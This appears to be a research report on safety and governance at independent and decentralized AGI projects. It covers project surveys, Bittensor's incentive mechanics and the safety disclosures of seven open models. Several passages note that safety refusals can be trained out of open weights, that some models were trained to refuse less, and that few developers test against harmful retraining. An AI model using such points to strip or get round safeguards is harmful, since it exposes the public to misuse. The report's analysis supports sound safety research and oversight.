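# Safety practices and governance among independent and decentralized AGI projects

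## The projects and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, unlike a program built for one task. Most of the money and computing power behind it belongs to a few companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier labs. Many other groups with far fewer resources also pursue AGI, or train large models and give them away. Some are professors who have worked on a single design for decades. Others are volunteers who met in a chat room, start-ups that train models on strangers' computers, or networks that pay contributors in their own digital currency. AI safety practices developed mostly around the frontier labs, and much of that work rests on the assumption that a company owns the model and can switch it off.

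### What counts as AGI

People disagree about where AGI begins, and some think it is already here. *A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. On this scale, two models that are now old, GPT-4 and GPT-5, score 27% and 57%, and both are especially weak in long-term memory.

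In September 2026, just after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that the model had achieved AGI. Roytburg (2026) covered the post for Fortune in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither of them defined AGI or gave a test for it.

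The AGI Society, a scholarly association, replied within days with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game and noted that no test is generally accepted. Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between moves, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. But nobody had run Astra on several of the other proposed tests. The Society also warned against crediting Astra with a mathematical proof that a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had produced. Information Age reported that ARC Prize, the group behind the puzzles, said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

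Ben Goertzel heads both the AGI Society and SingularityNET, one of the independent projects described below, according to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. That is a reason to read the Society's verdict on a rival's model with some care, though the scores it cites are public.

### Four kinds of project

Surveys have counted several dozen AGI projects around the world. Those outside the frontier labs and the large technology companies fall roughly into four kinds, which differ most in who funds them and who makes their decisions.

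The oldest kind of project is the university cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind in which memory, reasoning, learning and goals are specified parts. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Laird continued the work at the University of Michigan, and American military research agencies have funded much of it. Pei Wang of Temple University develops NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which is meant to reason sensibly with too little knowledge and time. It has relied more on university posts, students and volunteers than on large grants. AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, comes from Kristinn Thórisson's group in Reykjavik and grew out of an EU-funded research project. In all three projects, the lead researcher and a few colleagues set the direction, within the limits of any grant.

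Open-source and nonprofit model groups work on language models, as the frontier labs do. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord and later became a nonprofit institute with its own staff, funded by donations and grants. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has much more money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and his fortune has provided most of its funding, supplemented by public and corporate grants. It has the usual chief executive and board. Marin, which began at Stanford University, trains its models in public view. Its researchers post each experiment online before they run it, and outsiders can propose their own. Google has donated much of the computing time.

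Other projects are run by small companies funded by venture capital. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that by mid-2025 Nous Research had raised $50 million, Prime Intellect $20 million and Pluralis Research $7.6 million. Nous is best known for its Hermes models, which it makes by further training other developers' open models. Prime Intellect rents out computing power and organizes training runs over the internet. Pluralis works on splitting a model among its contributors so that none of them holds a full copy. All three talk about community ownership, but formally they are start-ups controlled by their founders and investors.

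Token networks are the fourth kind. They run on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and pay participants in a tradable token for computing, models or services. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that also funds AGI research, raised about $36 million by selling tokens in 2017. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to apply Bitcoin's mechanics to AI (Fortune, 2025).

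These kinds overlap. Goertzel also leads the OpenCog Foundation, whose Hyperon system is a cognitive architecture, so his work falls under both the first and fourth kinds. Nous Research is a company, but it coordinates training through a blockchain.

### Open weights and open source

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. It can also release the model with "open weights", which means publishing the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. People can learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model.

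"Open source" requires more, but people disagree about how much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Ai2's models, uses a demanding definition that requires the weights, training data and code. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) placed EleutherAI, Ai2 and Marin in this group. He called openness a spectrum, since Nvidia, for one, releases much of its training data but not all. *The Open Source AI Definition* of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source for ordinary software, requires the code and "data information". BigDATAwire (2024) explained that the developer can keep the data itself private if it describes the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

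Even this weaker standard is rarely met. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases shipped the data recipe the definition requires. This matters for safety because outsiders can test a model's behaviour with open weights alone, but they need the data and code to trace where a behaviour came from. Licences also vary. DeepSeek publishes under the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue.

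Lambert's open-weights column contains Meta and four Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu). The Chinese companies are not independent projects in the sense used here, since they train near the frontier and have far more staff and computing power than EleutherAI or Nous. They still belong in the discussion because their models are widely used. In August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and by Mozilla's count seven of those eight came from China. Independent developers also often start from these companies' models, as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-2 on one from Alibaba. The Chinese companies make a useful comparison because they release models the same way the independents do but have much more money. If a small group publishes no safety tests and a rich open-weight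 company publishes none either, lack of money is at best part of the explanation.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which developers have usually put in one building because the chips must exchange data constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically combine their results by averaging. Low-communication algorithms reduce this communication, often by a factor of up to 500, according to Kryś and colleagues, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on several continents and synchronized the copies once every 38 minutes.

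Both single organizations and groups of separate computer owners use these methods. A frontier lab may spread a run over several data centres because no single site has enough electricity, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, in which one organization is in charge throughout. In decentralized training, many separately owned computers work on one model together over the internet. Their definition of decentralized training also excludes any central coordinator, but they concede that no training protocol has yet achieved this. Somebody still writes the software, and often somebody runs a server that merges the copies of the model or tells each machine what to do. So for now, the practical way to distinguish the two is by who owns the machines. A distributed run has one owner for a regulator to find, while a decentralized run may have hundreds, plus a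 coordinator with only loose control over them.

### How a token network works

Bittensor is a useful example because its documentation is detailed. The network consists of subnets, each a small market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, storing data or making predictions. According to Bittensor's *The network*, an owner registers the subnet and defines the task, miners do the work on their own machines, and validators score the miners. To become a validator, a participant needs enough stake (tokens locked in the network). People who do no work themselves can place their tokens behind a validator and receive a share of its earnings. The system is permissionless, meaning that anyone who pays the registration fee can join, under a cryptographic key instead of a name.

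The pay comes from newly minted tokens. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the default split as 18% for the owner, 41% for the miners, and 41% for the validators and their backers. A block comes every 12 seconds, and the accounts settle every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes. A new subnet that pays out one token per block therefore has 360 tokens to divide at each settlement. The owner gets 64.8, the miners share 147.6, and the validators and their backers share the other 147.6.

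Suppose the subnet has two equally good miners, Ann and Ben, and three validators. Two of the validators have 40% of the stake each and give both miners a score of 0.5. The third has the remaining 20%, is a friend of Ann's, and gives Ann 1 and Ben 0. The network first cuts every score down to the highest level that validators with about half the stake support, so the friend's 1 for Ann drops to 0.5. Ann's weighted total is then 0.5 and Ben's 0.4, so Ann collects 82 tokens and Ben 65.6. Ann gets about 56% of the miners' pay, compared with the 60% she would get if the network averaged the original scores by stake.

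If the friend instead holds 60% of the stake and the other two validators hold 20% each, the same rule produces the opposite result. The score of 1 for Ann now has the support of a majority of the stake, so it stands. Only 40% supports any score above zero for Ben, so the formula cuts Ben's scores to zero and Ann receives all 147.6 tokens. The formula rewards agreement among large holders, which is a good stand-in for quality as long as the holders of most of the stake are honest. It also applies in the same way whatever the work is. A subnet checks its models for dangerous abilities only if its owner makes that part of the task.

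Bittensor's *Releases* records that owners have been able to change these initial percentages since October 2026, with at most 33% going to the owner, at most 50% to the validators and at least 33% to the miners.

The word "decentralized" fits voting least well. Bittensor had no on-chain voting as of mid-2026. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades to the whole network, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. The developers have designed a replacement in which two of the three keyholders would approve a proposal and a body of at most 32 large participants could then block it, but their list of releases shows no launch so far. SingularityNET does hold votes. It belongs to the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, whose projects share a token called FET. FET holders choose which proposals get money from the alliance's grant programme, Deep Funding, according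 to the ASI Alliance's *Governance* page. Each member project still makes its own decisions, and Ocean Protocol, a founding member, has since withdrawn, as The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported.

### What frontier labs do about safety

This report compares all these projects with what the frontier labs usually do, which has five parts. Before releasing a model, the labs test it for dangerous capabilities: helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, and doing AI research on its own. Outside testers sometimes repeat some of these tests. The labs add safeguards, including training the model to refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. They protect the weights from theft. They publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities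 they worry about and what they will do if they find them. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They also report serious incidents to the public or to a government. Much of the detail appears in a model card, a document released with the model that describes its training, tests, uses and limits.

This is a basis for comparison, not an ideal. The companies wrote most of these rules for themselves and have revised them more than once.

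Common safety practices fit some projects better than others. Filters and account bans work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, so they don't restrict someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded weights, but anyone with modest skill and equipment can train them out. Guarding the weights makes no sense for a group whose purpose is to publish them, at least after release. A project building a cognitive architecture may have no large trained model to test, in which case the safety question becomes how the designers specify the system's goals. A volunteer group can test for dangerous capabilities as a company can, though on a smaller scale, and has more reason to do so before release because it cannot take back published weights.

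## Surveys of AGI projects and their attention to safety

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank that studies threats to civilization, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world and record what each one does about safety. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72. While earlier surveys had compared technical designs, these two recorded who ran each project, in which country, for what purpose, and whether its builders had shown any concern about the dangers.

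Game theory provided part of the reason for counting AGI projects. In 2016, Armstrong and colleagues published a model of a race to build AGI in which each team can save time by skimping on safety. The danger in the model grows with the number of teams and with how strongly each team prefers its own AGI to a rival's. It also grows when the teams are evenly matched, because saving a little time matters most in a close race. If the model is roughly right, the number of projects, their goals and their sizes all help indicate the risk, even without information about their safety work.

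### Finding the projects

Both surveys use only public information, such as papers, project websites and press articles. Fitzgerald and colleagues did most of the work for the second survey between June and September 2020. They started from the 2017 list, read three more years of the field's journal and conference proceedings, and ran keyword searches. They also used three sources that Baum had not: Crunchbase, a database of start-ups; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from people who had read the first survey.

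These additions account for nearly all of the growth. Of the 39 projects that were new to the list, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. Using only the old methods, the second survey would have listed 46 projects, one more than the first. The increase from 45 to 72 over three years therefore mostly reflects a better search rather than a boom in the field. To correct for this, Fitzgerald and colleagues revised the 2017 figures, adding 25 projects that were active at the time but that Baum had missed. The revised count is at least 70 projects in 2017, compared with 72 in 2020.

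The 2020 survey counted a project as active if it had published any update, even a blog post, in the previous three years, so it included one that had publicly disbanded in 2019. It set aside 39 others that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some of these may have used the term to attract attention, according to the survey.

The biggest exclusion was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which is how developers make today's language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out any group that did only deep learning, unless it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They explained that there were far too many deep learning projects to survey individually, and that including them would have overwhelmed the rest of the survey. They included OpenAI and DeepMind, which named AGI as their aim, but excluded Google Brain,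 Google's other big AI group at the time, because it worked mostly on narrower problems. They also searched seven large technology companies carefully, including Alibaba, and found no AGI projects at any of them.

The surveys cover some of the independent projects well and others hardly at all. Soar, NARS, AERA, OpenCog and SingularityNET are all on the 2020 list. EleutherAI was just starting when the researchers collected their data, and a volunteer group that trained language models without declaring AGI as its goal would not have qualified anyway. The surveys offer no baseline for the open-model groups or the companies that train models over the internet.

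Most of the projects surveyed were very small. Of the 72 projects, 30 had about five full-time people or fewer, and another 23 had between about five and 15. The smallest seem to have been one person's hobby. Only four had around 50 people or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

### What counted as attention to safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues read what each project had published and sorted the projects into four categories. A project was "active" if it had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" if the researchers could not find enough information to judge.

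Many projects took more than one position on safety, and the survey classified them generously. A project that did some safety work counted as active even if it argued that the worries were misguided, and one that both acknowledged and disputed the dangers counted as moderate. Susaro, a small company near Cambridge, England, recognized that AGI might be risky but dismissed the risk as implausible if the system is built correctly, and the survey still counted it as engaged with safety. Cerenaut Research, an Australian project, discussed only near-term harms such as job losses, racial bias and misinformation. Brain Simulator II and DeepBrainz, by contrast, had written at length about long-term dangers and what to do about them.

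A project could dismiss safety concerns without being careless, because researchers disagreed, and still do, about how hard the problem is. Some think that a small mistake in specifying an AGI's goals could be fatal. Others, including Goertzel, have argued that people who take reasonable care can train an AGI to have safe goals. A few hold that AGI will never outsmart humanity, or that the prospect is too remote to worry about. Someone with that last view has thought about safety and has a reason not to work on it.

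The label "active" is just as broad. In a 2017 risk model that the survey describes, Barrett and Baum list six conditions that must all hold before a self-improving AI causes a catastrophe: superintelligence is possible, someone builds the system that starts the process, containment fails, the builders fail to give the system safe goals, the system does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. A project could work on containment, goals or deterrence, with one part-time researcher or a whole department, and the survey would still classify it as "active". The survey measures whether a project had any safety work to show, not whether the work was good, which would be very hard to judge from public web pages.

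### The results

| Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 found by the 2017 survey | 13 (29%) | 4 (9%) | 2 (4%) | 26 (58%) |
| 70 running in 2017, as counted in 2020 | 16 (23%) | 11 (16%) | 4 (6%) | 39 (56%) |
| 72 running in 2020 | 18 (25%) | 12 (17%) | 4 (6%) | 38 (53%) |

All three rows use the categories as Fitzgerald and colleagues applied them in 2020, so the top row may differ a little from what Baum first published.

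Comparing the lower two rows shows little change over time. Two more projects were active on safety in 2020 than in 2017, one more was moderate, and one fewer was unspecified. The totals stayed similar even though 13 projects dropped out and 15 joined. Only two projects from the original survey changed in ways that led the researchers to move them to a different safety category. AI safety was becoming a recognized research field during these years, with its own teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, but there was little sign of this among the other projects on the list.

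The top two rows show that only three of the 25 projects Baum missed, or 12%, were active on safety, compared with 29% of the ones he found. Most of the missed projects were at private companies. Projects that were harder to find were thus less likely to have visible safety work. Fitzgerald and colleagues call their 2020 count of 72 projects a lower bound, because they searched mainly in English and some projects had yet to go public. Six of the projects they backdated to 2017 had no website until later, and they guessed that about as many were hidden in 2020. If the projects missing from the 2020 count resemble the ones Baum missed, the true share active on safety that year was somewhat lower than the reported 25%.

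### What silence can mean

The survey lists 38 of its 72 projects as "unspecified", so most conclusions drawn from it depend on how readers interpret that category. If all 38 ignored safety, only the 30 active and moderate projects were engaged with it, or 42% of the field. If all 38 were paying attention to safety, the figure rises to 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the data alone do not rule out anything in between. Open hostility to safety was rare among the 34 projects whose position the researchers could identify, of which 30 were engaged and four were dismissive.

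Fitzgerald and colleagues lean towards the gloomier reading. They acknowledge that relying on public information may overstate the neglect, since a project can attend to safety without saying so, but they still call the data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect". They interpret silence about profit very differently. Only three projects said that they were trying to make a profit, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies, and the researchers sensibly infer that the other 42 probably had an unstated profit motive rather than no interest in money.

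A company may well prefer to talk about curing disease than about its profit margins, but it has no such reason to conceal safety work, which reflects well on it and is easy to mention. So when a company with a large website and many staff publishes nothing about safety, it is reasonable to suspect that it does little safety work. Some of the unspecified projects were companies of this sort, with considerable funding.

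But the argument weakens quickly as the projects get smaller. A single programmer with a GitHub page may have written nothing except installation instructions, and a professor who publishes only technical papers has no customers to reassure. For such projects, "unspecified" is almost no evidence of their attitude to safety, and the survey includes far more of them than of big companies.

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks partly so that outsiders can check their conduct against their promises. By that standard, a project that does good safety work in private still falls short, because nobody else can rely on it. The survey is better evidence of what projects disclosed than of what they did in private. A regulator or member of the public who looked up these projects in 2020 would have found no stated position on safety at just over half of them and dedicated safety work at a quarter.

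### Whether academics were the main problem

Both surveys report that academic projects paid less attention to safety than corporate projects did. Baum found that academic projects tended to describe their goal as advancing knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety than corporate projects, which tended to speak of benefiting humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that academic projects "in particular have done relatively little to address safety issues". They suggest that universities set up review boards for risky AI research, like those that already vet experiments on people.

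The 2020 counts only weakly support this. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were actively or moderately engaged with safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic projects (38%). If the researchers had found evidence of engagement at one more academic project, the academic share would have been 46%, slightly above the corporate share.

If the 24 "engaged" labels were assigned at random among these 55 corporate and academic projects, the academic projects would receive five or fewer about 46% of the time. This gives a sense of how easily chance could produce such a difference, but it isn't a formal test, because the survey tried to list every project instead of drawing a random sample.

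The nonprofits look much better, with three of four engaged: OpenCog, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo, and Big Mother, a British project. But a group of four is too small for percentages, and these three had been founded or led by people who wanted to shape how AGI turns out. Of the eleven projects that had no institution, belonged only to a government, or were both a company and a nonprofit, just two were engaged. One of the two is almost certainly OpenAI, which was doing safety research with DeepMind at the time. So probably only one of the other ten, seven of which had no institution, had shown any concern about safety. If there is a weak spot in these numbers, it is among unaffiliated enthusiasts, whom no university review board or company director oversees.

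Of the 42 projects that the survey did not find to be engaged with safety, 23 were purely corporate and eight were purely academic. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2020 survey describes three clusters: academic projects, corporate projects that are active on safety and say they want to benefit humanity, and small private companies that are not active on safety and have a variety of goals. An average over all companies hides the difference between the last two clusters.

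Whether a project engages with safety is slightly more closely tied to its stated purpose than to its type of institution. Among projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 of 20 were engaged with safety, compared with four of 11 among those with purely intellectual goals. Those four were the French robotics group FLOWERS, the brain model Leabra, Wang's NARS, and the Swiss company NNAISENSE. This fits Fitzgerald and colleagues' explanation that people who see AGI as a scientific puzzle think less about its effects than people who see it as a way to change the world. The difference is also partly a result of the method. A project that publishes a statement about benefiting humanity has already written the sort of page where a sentence about risk is likely to appear, so the codes for goals and safety may both reflect a project's habit of writing such pages.

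The projects in the table are also not independent of one another. Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist, started both of the Lausanne projects. Patrick Hammer had worked on NARS before creating another listed project, ANSNA, at the same university, and Marcus Hutter, the theorist behind AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues see these links as hopeful, because people who know each other can cooperate on safety instead of racing. The links also mean that counting all 72 projects separately overstates the number of independent attitudes to safety.

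Even if academic projects neglected safety, they were a shrinking part of the field. According to the survey, the number of projects based at least partly in universities fell from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, while the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39.

### What became of the projects

University projects usually ended because their leaders left. Of the 12 projects that vanished from Baum's list by 2020, at least five stopped when the researcher in charge moved on or retired. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee, who ran DeSTIN, went into industry, as did Joscha Bach, who had built MicroPsi. Pat Langley, who led Icarus, took a post in New Zealand. SNePS ended when Stuart Shapiro retired. Claes Strannegård dropped one AGI project for another that is also on the list. Among the companies, the Montreal start-up Maluuba disappeared after Microsoft bought and dissolved it.

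The survey's categories don't capture how a project's small size affects safety. When a project consists of one professor and a few students, its safety policy is the professor's opinion, and it lasts as long as the professor stays interested. If the code is public, it remains available after the professor loses interest and the policy lapses. In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had at least some of their AGI code free to download online, and another five would send it on request.

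Turnover has continued since the survey. Uber had already closed Uber AI Labs in May 2020, just before the researchers began collecting data, but the survey counted the lab because it had been active within the previous three years. In 2022, Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought Vicarious, a Californian company that the survey had ranked among the six largest projects. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, when its ten years of European funding ran out. Doug Lenat, who had been adding common-sense knowledge to the Cyc system by hand since 1984, died the same year. OpenCog continues as Hyperon, which SingularityNET still funds.

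The 2020 survey of AGI projects by Fitzgerald and colleagues put OpenAI and DeepMind in the same size class as Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Its table gave one row to each project, including those of people working alone in their spare time and a transhumanist's GitHub page. OpenAI and DeepMind have since grown into frontier labs with thousands of staff, and they now dominate the field.

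It makes sense to exclude those two companies from a study of independent projects. Both had safety research under way, so they belong among the 18 active projects. Without them, 16 of the remaining 70 projects (23%) were active and 28 (40%) were at least moderate, which barely changes the proportions. However, the remaining projects represent much less safety work, because the two companies must have accounted for a large part of all the work recorded in 2020. The 16 active projects that remain include efforts as small as one person's.

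The departures also weaken the survey's more hopeful conclusion. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that a dangerous race might be avoidable, partly because so many projects shared staff and humanitarian aims. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome depends on how the strongest competitors behave and how close together they are. Friendly ties among small research groups do little to slow a race among a few companies that are far ahead of them.

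New independent projects have replaced some that closed, often with the same people. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, leads an AGI program at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. George earlier helped Jeff Hawkins found Numenta, whose brain-inspired system HTM is on the 2020 list. Numenta's later research led to the Thousand Brains Project, an open-source effort to build learning machines based on Hawkins's theory of how the cortex works. John Carmack, the programmer best known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, started Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million from investors and the declared goal of building AGI.

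These newcomers have private money and experienced staff, whereas the old picture of an independent project was a poorly paid professor with a few students. They can't blame a lack of resources for saying nothing about safety, since a funded organization can afford at least to write down what it would do if its system began to work.

### A study by advocates of decentralization

Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center studied a different population in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published in October 2026. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the big AI companies and mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. Three of the organizations involved wrote their own case studies: OpenMined, which makes tools for analysing data without exposing it; the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain; and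 Civic AI.

The study finds that AI development need not end in concentration and that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier. Chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain in few hands, according to the study, but working alternatives exist everywhere else. It also finds that most of these alternatives are "outside the safety debate that concerns a few frontier systems".

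That last finding makes a different point from the 2020 survey, though it resembles the survey's finding that most projects said nothing about safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for evidence that builders were dealing with a danger and took the lack of such evidence as a bad sign. Vance-Law and Bligen describe the scope of the debate, which on their account is about a handful of very powerful models, not data-sharing standards or cooperatives that run modest models. The second and third findings are consistent with this, because a system that isn't trying to match the frontier gives less reason to fear what only a frontier model can do.

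Each organization, then, reached the view one would expect of it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute exists to study catastrophes, and its survey states that AGI poses a substantial risk to humanity. The Decentralization Research Center also has a cause. Its newsletter describes it as a supporter of "nonpartisan decentralization research", but Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Samuel Vance-Law* describes it as a nonprofit "that advocates for decentralization". Its co-founder and executive director, Connor Spelliscy, previously co-founded two industry groups, the Blockchain Association and the Canadian Web3 Council, and advises cryptocurrency foundations on advocacy, according to his CoinDesk speaker page. The center is due to publish policy recommendations in 2027, and a finding that most decentralized AI lies outside the safety debate would make it easier to argue that safety rules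 should exempt decentralized AI.

Interviews with the people who build and study a set of systems also tend to reveal how the systems work and what their makers hope for, but they are a poor way to find out what could go wrong. Case studies by the builders are worse for that purpose. These limits don't make the finding false. Much of what the study covers is not a model, and a data standard, for example, doesn't need to be tested for its ability to help make a biological weapon.

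The finding holds less well for projects that release or modify capable models. A small group that starts from a much richer company's open weights, as Nous Research and Prime Intellect have done, acquires the model's abilities by downloading it. Such a group's absence from the safety debate means only that it has not taken part, and does not indicate how capable its models are.

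## What open-model groups and decentralized trainers publish about safety

The 2020 survey asked whether a project had shown any concern about safety. Readers can ask more specific questions about a released model, because its developer usually publishes a model card and often a technical report. Judging by what frontier labs do, the useful questions are whether the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and had outsiders test it. It also matters whether the developer has a safety framework or a usage policy, and whom to contact when something goes wrong.

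### Seven releases

Two of the seven models compared here were produced on the same Bittensor subnet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained with at least 70 participants, none of whom needed approval to join. After Covenant AI left the network, another team used the subnet to produce a smaller model, which it documents in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

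INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4 began as other companies' open models. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), according to the *INTELLECT-3* model card. Nous Research built the two larger Hermes 4 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 from scratch, and the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did the same with Apertus, a public model. The last entry, described in EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* card, is a set of 18 experimental models for safety research.

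| Model | Dangerous-capability tests | Training to refuse | Outside safety tests | Safety framework or use policy | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None; Apache 2.0 licence | An author's email |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | None reported | None documented | None reported | Advice to deployers only; Apache 2.0 licence | None given |
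| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established | MIT and Apache 2.0 licences; policy not established | An author's email |
| Hermes 4 (2025) | Not established | Trained to refuse less | Not established | Meta's use policy covers the Llama-based versions | Not established |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Not established | Yes | Not established | Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines | General email |
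| Apertus (2025) | Not established | Trained on a charter of values | Not established | Its own use policy | Emails for general, privacy and copyright requests |
| EleutherAI's experimental models (2025) | Yes, on a stand-in for bioweapons knowledge | No chat training | A government institute was a research partner | None in the paper | Public chat channel |

"None reported" means that the developer's documents have nothing on the point, and "not established" leaves the question open.

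Covenant AI's documents are detailed. Its report by Lidin and colleagues gives the learning rate at each stage, the company that stored the files, and the model's scores on about a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They trained the base model on conversations, code, and mathematics and science problems to make it a chatbot, and they don't mention including examples of refusing requests. The data may still have contained some, since public collections of chatbot conversations often do. The report comes closest to discussing misuse in an appendix of sample answers, where the chatbot, asked for the benefits and risks of open-source AI, lists "malicious exploitation" among the risks.

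The team considered only attackers who might spoil the training. Its software scores each participant's contribution, rejects apparent copies and limits the influence of any one machine. The problems listed in an early progress post, Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, were validators running out of memory and participants falling out of sync. The base model's card, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B*, has no section on risks or limitations.

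Dendrite Holdings is much franker in its model card for Teutonic-I. Under limitations, it writes, "No safety alignment is documented." The card does not identify the 12 datasets behind the competition that produced the model or describe any filtering. Participants each chose their own training data, and a new version won solely by predicting text measurably better than the reigning one. Dendrite also warns that the files needed to turn text into the model's input are missing, and it recommends that anyone deploying the model add moderation, access controls and human oversight.

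The two Bittensor models look alike in the safety work done on them. But a company planning to build a product would learn from Teutonic-I's card, and not from Covenant AI's, that it must do the safety work itself.

Ai2, a nonprofit, and Apertus, a public Swiss project, publish more. Ai2 released the examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals it used to train OLMo 3, so outsiders can see what it taught the model to decline. It still warns in the model card that users can easily get harmful content out of the model. The Apertus team wrote a charter of values for its model to follow, and it released the data and training code along with the weights, as Mozilla noted. It also provides contact addresses for privacy and copyright complaints, partly because of European law. These addresses are the closest thing in the table to a channel for reporting incidents.

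INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4 were both built from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the training that makes a chatbot polite and cautious. They inherited the base models' knowledge, but not any refusals that Zhipu or Meta trained into its own chatbot. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for a model of its size in mathematics, code, science and reasoning. A safety test of the original company's chatbot provides little evidence of how a model built this way will respond to a dangerous request.

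### Reading a gap in the documents

The best-resourced open developers leave many of the same gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports on ten of the most-downloaded open model families of 2025 for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially once weights are public. Six of the ten reports mentioned removing or selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to be harmful. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist such tampering, releasing it in stages for safety, or tracing its copies.

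DeepSeek, LG and Zhipu had nothing on any of the five. Zhipu's entry covers GLM-4.5, the model family INTELLECT-3 descends from. Open developers, whether well funded or not, normally publish little about the safety of their weights.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and this also applies to the table above. As in the 2020 survey, though, a missing mention is stronger evidence that nothing was done when the developer publishes a lot. Lidin and colleagues describe their evaluations at length, down to software versions, and all of them measure ability, so the most likely explanation is that they ran no others.

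Even proof that a project did no safety testing wouldn't show that its model is dangerous. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Lidin and colleagues compare it with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Testing whether Covenant-72B could help someone make biological weapons would probably have found little that people couldn't already get from stronger open models. Teutonic-I does better than Covenant-72B on most of the benchmarks its makers chose, but its page showed only 181 downloads in a month.

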